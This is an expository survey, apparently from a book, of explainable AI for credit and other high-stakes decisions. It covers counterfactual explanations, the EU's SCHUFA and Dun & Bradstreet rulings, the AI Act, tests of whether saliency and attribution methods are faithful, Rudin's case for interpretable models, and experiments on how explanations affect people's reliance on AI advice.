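Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam scores and their race, which was recorded only as black or white. Even this network had 941 adjustable numbers. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade.

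Some of the first results made no sense. With a simpler distance that ignored the different scales of the inputs, the program gave students fractional and negative values for race. When the researchers allowed only the two recorded values for race, it changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, it left grades unchanged and mainly changed exam scores, but it also changed the race of both black students to white.

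This finding is useful to an auditor because it proves that the network's predictions for those students depended on race, but it is useless as advice. Counterfactuals that omit race do not prove that the network ignored it, since the same network produced the white students' counterfactuals and none of them mentioned race. A lender could therefore send thousands of accurate letters that never mention a protected characteristic and still be using it. Wachter and colleagues considered large-scale statistical analysis a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

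The Charles River team's problem of too many counterfactuals arises with loans too. An applicant might get the loan by earning more, borrowing less or clearing another debt, and the smallest change might be the hardest to make. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different options and considering which facts each person can change. They leave open how to choose the options, so a company has considerable freedom over which true explanation to send.

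The method also treats the inputs as independent. A second experiment used a network that predicts diabetes risk for women of Pima heritage from eight inputs, including age, number of pregnancies and body mass index. One woman's counterfactual was an insulin level of 154.3. She cannot set that number directly, and anything she does to change it may change other inputs too. Similarly, a borrower who moves to a better-paid job may raise their income but reset their time in the current job to zero. The explanation shows only that the model's output would have been different if one number had changed and the rest had stayed the same.

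Wachter and colleagues accept this limit because accurate causal models are difficult to build and even harder to explain to the public. They also argue that assuming independence is sensible for someone checking their data for errors, since one wrong entry need not affect the others. The assumption is a poor one for someone planning the next two years, and the lender may also have replaced the model by then.

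For photographs, the smallest change that alters the result may be meaningless. An imperceptible alteration, like the one that produced the label "airliner" in the Grad-CAM test, fits the formula for a counterfactual but explains nothing a person could recognise. Wachter and colleagues did not consider the method reliable for images without further research.

### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

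European courts had to settle the legal argument. The first major case concerned who had made the decision to refuse a German applicant credit because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the logic of the procedure and asked it to erase data. A court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

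Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically or that refusing credit was a significant enough effect. It was unclear whether calculating a score counted as a decision, since SCHUFA did not itself lend money. If it did not count, applicants could be left without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how the score worked.

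The CJEU closed that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to object first, and a company can make such decisions only if an exception applies.

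The judgment did not determine how much a company must explain, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. That question was decided later, in a case about a phone contract.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and a ten-euro contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

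In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The Vienna city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling, saying the company had already met its duty, although it had disclosed nothing more. CK sued again. The Vienna court that heard the case noticed that the information given to CK indicated very good credit, while the profile used by the phone company had marked her as unable to pay €10 a month.

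An expert appointed by that court proposed that the company give CK the data used, the formula, the points she got for each factor, and the ranges of values that earned the same points. The expert also proposed that the company disclose scores the same formula had produced over a year, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. On 27 February 2025, it held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result in their case. This matched Selbst and Powles's reading on the main question. The Court reasoned, much as they had, that people who do not understand the grounds for a decision cannot properly contest it.

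The company must explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company cannot refuse to explain because the calculation is difficult. The judges also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the profile used against CK differed from the result it had reported to her.

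Together, these requirements mean that an explanation must be both faithful and understandable, and a trace of a complex model would not be understandable. As an alternative, the judges suggested that for a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not ask for the smallest change, and it left the Vienna court free to require something else.

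Companies can still cite trade secrets, but they no longer decide for themselves what to withhold. A company must give the material it claims is secret to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever access would expose a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

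The US and EU rules now treat the same letter differently. The table applies both sets of rules to the refused applicant with 14 points. The EU column is an inference from the judgment, since no court has ruled on these letters.

| What the lender tells the applicant | US credit rules | GDPR since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The score was below 20 | Not enough | Almost certainly not enough |
| Length of credit history | Enough | Probably not enough, as the applicant can't tell how it affected the result |
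| The full formula | Doubtful, unless the letter picks out the main reason | Not enough for a complex formula, though this one may be simple enough |
| A long history would have raised the score to 22 | Enough | A court could accept it |

The GDPR requires a fuller explanation than US law does, but it covers fewer decisions. The US duty applies even if a loan officer makes the decision without a computer, while the European right is limited to solely automated decisions, though the SCHUFA ruling loosened that limit. Enforcement can also be slow. After winning in Austria, CK waited more than five years to learn what kind of explanation she was entitled to, and her case then went back to the court in Vienna.

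### The AI Act's right to explanation

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final choice. High-risk uses include credit assessment and employment. The affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

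The organisation that uses the system owes this explanation, but it may have bought the system from someone else. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for such organisations, Article 13 is supposed to help by requiring the supplier to provide instructions containing the information the organisation needs to construct an explanation.

Of these two duties, only Article 86 applies in December 2026. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date under *Article 113*. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment and, as the National Law Review confirms, credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products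 such as medical devices.

Article 86 may be of little use in the meantime. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system yet. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that installs a credit model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design might never have to provide an explanation under the Act. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes. People turned down by private companies using older systems will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

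### Would attribution scores satisfy these laws?

None of these laws names SHAP, LIME or any other attribution method, and no US or EU regulator appears to have accepted attribution scores as sufficient on their own. The closest thing to approval is in the CFPB commentary, which allows methods that give results substantially similar to those of its two examples.

Shapley values meet that description exactly for a simple scorecard. When each factor has its own points, and the calculation treats the factors as independent, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points minus the average. In the scorecard example, the values would be −13 for income, −11 for credit history and −4 for time in the job, which are the shortfalls from the second permitted method. Using applicants who only just passed as the baseline would give the shortfalls from the first method.

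The match no longer holds for complex models, for which lenders most need such a method. When factors interact, the commentary gives no standard result to compare with. Attribution methods can also disagree about which factor matters most, and a lender free to choose among them could pick the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons. Lenders must describe the factors "actually considered or scored", so they cannot cite a factor that the model never used, but this duty does not determine how to rank the factors that it did use.

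In Europe, a list of attribution scores would also have to make sense to the person who receives it. For the refused applicant with 14 points, SHAP gives +2.75 to the steady job and −3.25 to the short credit history, compared with the average applicant. A US lender could correctly use those numbers to select "length of credit history" as the reason. A long history would have raised the score to 22, but an applicant who saw the numbers might add 3.25 to 14, get 17.25, and wrongly conclude that even a long history would not have secured the loan.

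## Do explanations describe the model? Tests of faithfulness and debugging since 2016

A lender who copies attribution scores into a refusal letter assumes that the scores describe the model. In 2016 researchers had no settled way to check this, or even a settled idea of what to check for. Lipton complained that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, although conference papers used it as if it were a mathematical term. He asked anyone who offered post hoc explanations to state a clear objective and show evidence of meeting it. He warned that developers might otherwise optimise explanations to please people. He compared this with college admissions, where officials credit decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality", words that often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

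The inventors of saliency methods had mostly judged them by how good the pictures looked. Over the next few years, other researchers began to test the methods.

### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

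In the first test, they took a network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the image, until none of the trained weights remained. After each step, they drew a new map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map.

In the second test, they shuffled the labels before training, so that a handwritten 0 might carry the label 7. Their network memorised the shuffled labels for over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. A method that produces much the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot be explaining how images relate to labels.

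| Method | What happened to the maps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Changed substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed when the weights did | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed when the weights did | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs changed | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had tested on crowd workers, combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Its fine detail probably came more from the photograph than from the network. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

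Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because it always assigns zero to a pixel that equals its baseline. With a black baseline, the black background around a white digit stays blank, so the digit's shape remains visible even when the network's weights are random. The signs of the pixels' scores do change, which someone looking only at the picture could easily miss. When the researchers included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers.

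*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the images used. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. Failing a check therefore counts against a method only for the kind of task tested.

Passing the randomisation test proves even less. The test is still in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which describes an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. The classifier's maps changed a great deal when its weights were randomised, and the paper concludes that they highlight what the model really sees. But the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and a map that does so can still be wrong about which patches mattered.

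### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often found that the methods disagreed, meaning that they picked different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all the interviewees expected the numbers to differ, and they didn't count that as disagreement. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the decision under one method and against it under another.

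Krishna and colleagues used these complaints to define measures of how closely two explanations agree. Suppose one method's top three reasons for a refusal are income, credit history and debt, in that order, and another's are credit history, income and age. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.

They compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on several kinds of model and data. For a neural network that classified defendants as high or low risk from seven facts about them, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in orders closer to opposite than to identical for at least some defendants. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and SHAP scored the same large segments of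 each image and had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Even one method can change its ranking when the baseline changes, as it did for the lender's scorecard. Disagreement becomes a problem because people treat the lists as rival answers to one question and then have to choose between them.

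Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies to study how people choose between them. A third of the reasons participants gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's often-repeated figure, that 86% resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all, combines the first two groups, which make up 12 of these 14 people.

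Judging explanations by intuition selects the most plausible one. This works when the model behaves as expected, but people have little need for an explanation in that case.

Fidelity is hard to measure. The obvious test deletes the features that a method ranks highest, but Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the model has never seen inputs with such gaps. Hooker and colleagues responded by retraining the model without those features and measuring how much worse it did. However, Krishna and colleagues point out that someone explaining another company's model usually cannot retrain it. Outsiders also have more reason to want such a test, because researchers have shown that a model's owner can deliberately make explanations mislead an auditor.

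*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with a setting for how much agreement the developer wants. This would spare people an arbitrary choice between conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both mislead, so agreement produced by this training is weaker evidence of faithfulness than agreement that arises without it.

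### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive attribution from SHAP or integrated gradients does not reliably mean that more of the feature would raise the output, and that a zero does not reliably mean that the feature makes no difference. Many people interpret attributions as if both were true.

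Two hypothetical lenders score applicants only on income. Lender A gives one point per $1,000. Lender B gives two points per $1,000 up to $40,000, then subtracts three for every further $1,000. An applicant who earns $50,000 scores 50 with both. Compared with someone who has no income, both methods credit income with 50 points for each lender. Yet a raise would increase the applicant's score with lender A and reduce it with lender B.

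The problem comes from completeness, the property that attributions add up to the whole difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues had counted this as a strength. But a complete attribution covers the whole change in income from zero to $50,000, while the applicant wants to know what a further change from $50,000 would do.

The main theorem applies under three conditions:

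- The method is complete and also linear, which means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
- The model could be any member of a fairly rich family, one that can combine the local behaviour in question with simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size qualify, but linear models do not.

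For any two local behaviours, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts", no rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone can do better in the worst case than random guessing. A rule that recognises every helping model at least 80% of the time will recognise some hurting models at most 20% of the time. Someone who ignored the explanation and said "helps" at random in 80% of cases would get the same results.

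This is a worst-case result because it requires the rule to work for every model in the family, and training might rarely produce a scoring curve as odd as lender B's. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tables of data and three image collections, with ten trained networks for each. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tables, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, as one would expect of methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

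As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose a user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the feature does. By their formula, five random trials would detect a sensitive model about 92% of the time without ever misclassifying an insensitive one as sensitive. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the number of trials rises to roughly 20,000.

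This favours counterfactual explanations in one respect and shows a risk in some scientific uses of attribution. A program that searches for the change that would reverse a refusal has already run the model on the altered application, so its answer is correct about the model at that point. One example of the risk is a study of cancer trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The criteria may have had no effect, but the values alone cannot establish that.

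### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

Engineers debugging a model can often use a rough explanation, as long as it points them towards the fault. They most want to find shortcuts, where a model gets the right answer from a cue unrelated to the task. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' faces, and failed when he could not see them.

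Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known case in machine learning in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Their heat maps showed that an image classifier was relying on a source tag, a line of text printed on some of the photographs. Nobody had added the tag to test the classifier, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately used photographs of wolves in snow.

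In 2020 several groups announced systems that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that such systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that they failed when tested in new hospitals. They blamed the way developers had gathered the training images, which made shortcuts very easy to learn. They also found that testing a model on outside data is not enough to rule out shortcuts, which makes it more valuable to look inside the model.

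Later work supports the diagnosis. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small models, each built to respond to only one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If one of these "detectives" can separate COVID-19 patients from the rest, the shortcut is present in the data. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason why no X-ray models from the first year of the pandemic were clinically usable. Both papers describe looking for the fault in the data before there is a finished model to explain.

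### Faults that nobody was looking for

These successes are individual cases, and researchers who find nothing in heat maps rarely publish that result. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues instead planted several kinds of fault and checked which ones the explanations revealed.

To create one fault, the researchers put every bird in the training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The attribution methods correctly highlighted the background. To create another fault, the researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training images. The methods were little use here, because the attribution map for a mislabelled dog looked much the same whether the network had learned from the wrong label or the right one.

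They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend it. People firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see its wrong answers. Most noticed that the maps for the network that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong part of the picture. Their median ratings for that network were 2 or 3, depending on the method, and some still recommended it.

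In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered an engineer who does not know which spurious correlation to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to all the images of children before puberty. They trained others on images with a striped pattern or a slightly blurred background. They repeated this with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

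When an image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could confirm the suspicion. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who suspected it. The methods also raised false alarms, because healthy networks, which ignored the tag, often produced maps that highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means that a map highlights only the tag, maps for the dog photographs scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for the faulty networks and between 0.73 and 0.81 for the healthy ones.

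An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might look only at images without it, where an explanation has no tag to highlight. On ordinary bone-age images, three of the four methods produced visibly different maps for the faulty network and a healthy one, but an engineer would have no healthy network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, proposing a score that compares all types of explanation on this task. It finds that some of them may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

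The 2022 study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale, and the researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| What people saw | Healthy model, no warning | Healthy model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
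| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who were not warned, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop that still left them undecided. Those who saw influential training images also gave the healthy model a 3. Only people who were warned and saw concept scores, which can include the suspected shortcut by name, rejected the faulty model.

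The results from planted faults are fairly consistent with the real discoveries. Lapuschkin's and DeGrave's groups were specialists who examined models with shortcuts in mind, and the shortcuts they found left visible traces in the images. Explanations seem to be good for checking a suspected fault but poor at revealing an unsuspected one. Choosing the right method may help a little. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) recommends running faithfulness tests on the model first, then debugging with whichever method does best. In its tests on a model with a planted shortcut, a smoothed version of integrated gradients scored better than the plain one.

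### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin advised using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions partly because, she argued, a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. When an explanation is right for only 90% of cases, a reader cannot tell whether their case is among the other 10%.

Cynthia Rudin thought saliency maps left out too much even when they were correct. They show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in a photograph of a husky look almost identical. Papers usually print only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

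Complexity also does harm in ordinary use. COMPAS, the re-arrest tool, needs more than 130 answers about each person. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspected that many judges do not know this. A judge using a short list of rules could see what was missing and allow for it.

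Her most disputed claim is that interpretable models are not less accurate. She called the trade-off a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features, and printed DARPA's graph of it as an example of "blind belief". She also objected to comparing methods only once, on a fixed dataset. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the model, noticing mistakes in the records and starting again produced much bigger gains. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. An interpretable model did as well as the black boxes, and its makers won a prize.

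Rudin suggested two possible laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require companies that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. This would settle many arguments about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability case by case, because companies would have to try the alternatives before dismissing them.

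### Replies on accuracy, images and cost

For tabular data, most of the evidence supports Rudin. Learned rules and additive models had performed almost as well as neural networks, or better, on the pneumonia data. Krishna and colleagues were not trying to settle the question, but they report the test accuracy of the four models they trained on each of two tabular datasets.

| Model | Defendants' risk category | German loan applicants |
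|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |

Logistic regression, the simplest of the four models, ties for first on one dataset and is one point behind the leader on the other. Both datasets are small, with only 200 applicants in the German test, and the researchers may not have tuned the complex models as thoroughly as a company would. Much larger datasets give a complex model more opportunity to find patterns that a simple one misses.

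The argument is harder to extend to images and text. For images, Rudin proposed a network that compares parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network has selected. It then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a label. For example, it might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers each resemble a prototype from that species. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. The comparisons are a faithful explanation because the network calculates its label from them. But the explanation is incomplete, because the similarity scores still come from a deep network, and a reader can see that two patches match but not always why.

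Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, conceded in 2026 that no such design exists for large language models. This limits how much of AI her advice covers, but it does not weaken her case about credit and criminal justice.

Rudin accepted that interpretable models take more work to build. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem, and many organisations have no one trained to do it. She thought the extra work worthwhile when a mistake can deprive someone of their freedom. A company has less reason to agree, because it can charge for a secret model but would struggle to charge for a few rules that anyone could copy.

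Before Rudin wrote, Lipton had pointed out that simple models often match complex ones only after experts have heavily prepared the inputs, and that a short formula made of obscure inputs is hard to understand. Readable weights can also mislead. In a linear model, vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, because older people are both more vulnerable and more likely to be vaccinated. In both cases, the weights would faithfully describe their model. Lipton also warned that choosing a model doctors trusted might mean giving up one that would have helped more patients.

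### Many good models for the same data

Rudin gave a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and she called these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. She admitted that a small change in the data could lead to a quite different model being chosen, but she saw an advantage in letting experts choose the one they find clearest.

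*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses the same fact to prove that when features rise and fall together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a lender's records include both salary and tax paid. One model may rely mostly on salary and another, equally accurate, mostly on tax. A faithful ranking must put salary first for one model and tax first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking has to place every feature above or below every other, so it cannot meet both demands. The core proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it.

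The size of the problem depends on the kind of model. For gradient-boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two correlated features, where ρ is their correlation, and adjusts the formula to fit experiments. At a correlation of 0.9, the unadjusted ratio is more than 5 to 1. For Lasso, the regression that LIME uses to select features, the ratio is infinite because Lasso can keep one feature and drop the other.

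Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, this result does not depend on how a method calculates its scores, so a better attribution method would not avoid it. It also applies to interpretable models, because the weights themselves depend on which twin the training happened to favour. The lender could give up completeness and report that salary and tax are tied. The paper offers companies and regulators a template for disclosing the instability. Without such disclosure, a lender who retrains the model every year could refuse the same applicant twice and accurately give salary as the main reason the first time and tax the second.

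## Do explanations help people decide? Experiments since 2018

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help a loan officer decide whether to follow the model's recommendation to refuse an applicant. The earlier experiments with auditors and insolvency specialists had shown that explanations make people agree with a system more often. From about 2018, researchers increasingly measured whether people agreed with the system when it was right and disagreed when it was wrong.

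### What people want from an explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on explanation by philosophers, psychologists and other social scientists. He described everyday explanations as contrastive (why the lender said no instead of yes), selective (citing one or two causes) and social (adapted to the listener).

Explanations of this kind satisfy people, but they don't guarantee better decisions. A short, well-chosen list of causes may leave out the very fault that a loan officer needs to notice. Researchers therefore have to test explanations, and some tests come much closer to real use than others. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, summarise three levels of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed in 2017:

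- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task. Loan officers, for example, decide on applications.
- **Human-grounded:** ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers measure a stand-in such as the size of a decision tree, as Craven and Shavlik did with TREPAN.

Testing explanations without people is the cheapest method, but it relies on the assumption that the measure used in place of people's responses matters to users. Most well-known experiments since 2018 have used crowd workers, who do short tasks online for small payments.

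### Eighty correct decisions without any judgement

Suppose a system recommends whether to approve each of 100 loan applications and is right 80 times. One loan officer always agrees with it. Another disagrees with 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations, but also with 8 of the 80 right ones.

| | Always agrees | Sometimes disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
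| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions if the system is right only 60 times | 60 | 70 |

Both officers make 80 correct decisions, but only one has some idea when to doubt the system. If the economy changes so that the system is right only 60 times in 100, and both officers keep their habits, the one who sometimes disagrees will make 10 more correct decisions than the one who always agrees. Researchers would not have predicted this from a questionnaire about trust, on which the officer who always agrees might have scored higher.

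The usual measure of overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, which is 100% for one officer and 60% for the other. This measure also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a 2025 paper, describes a stricter method, in which people decide once before they see the recommendation and again afterwards. People overrely if they give up a right answer for wrong advice, and rely too little if they keep a wrong answer despite right advice. Reliance can't be measured when the recommendation matches the person's original answer.

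### Predicting the system and using it

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether a popular human-grounded task gives the same results as a real decision. They showed people photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the system would decide, and 62% said they would rather work with the version that showed similar meals than the one that listed ingredients. In another, people judged the meals themselves. Of the 65 who received the system's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted that version more. But when the system was wrong, people answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63%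 with similar meals, so a designer who followed these users' preferences would have chosen the explanation that led to more mistakes in those cases.

People scored 46% with no help, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. Always agreeing with the system would have scored slightly higher, because it was right 75% of the time. The two groups without explanations also had only 18 and 19 people.

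### An apartment with three bathrooms

Rudin expected users of a simple model to notice and allow for what it left out. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar idea in four experiments with 3,800 people.

In the first experiment, 1,250 crowd workers estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Most had help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some of them could see the model's formula. The models gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

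People who saw the two-fact formula best predicted the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, people with any of the models did better than people without one, but worse than the model itself.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average.

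Two further experiments suggest why seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. When people estimated every price before they saw the model, those who later saw the formula corrected the mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the formula had probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

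Asking for an estimate before and after also let them calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, giving it a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave about the same weight to the two-fact model, whose workings they could see, as to the eight-fact model, whose workings were hidden.

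These results count against the assumption that people will spot a model's errors once they can read it. They are weaker evidence about judges or doctors, who might use the same short list of rules every day. The crowd workers also received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for careful estimates.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

In many experiments that seemed to show a benefit from explanations, the AI system was far more accurate than the people using it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites one on fake hotel reviews in which people scored 51% alone and 75% with help, while the system scored 87%.

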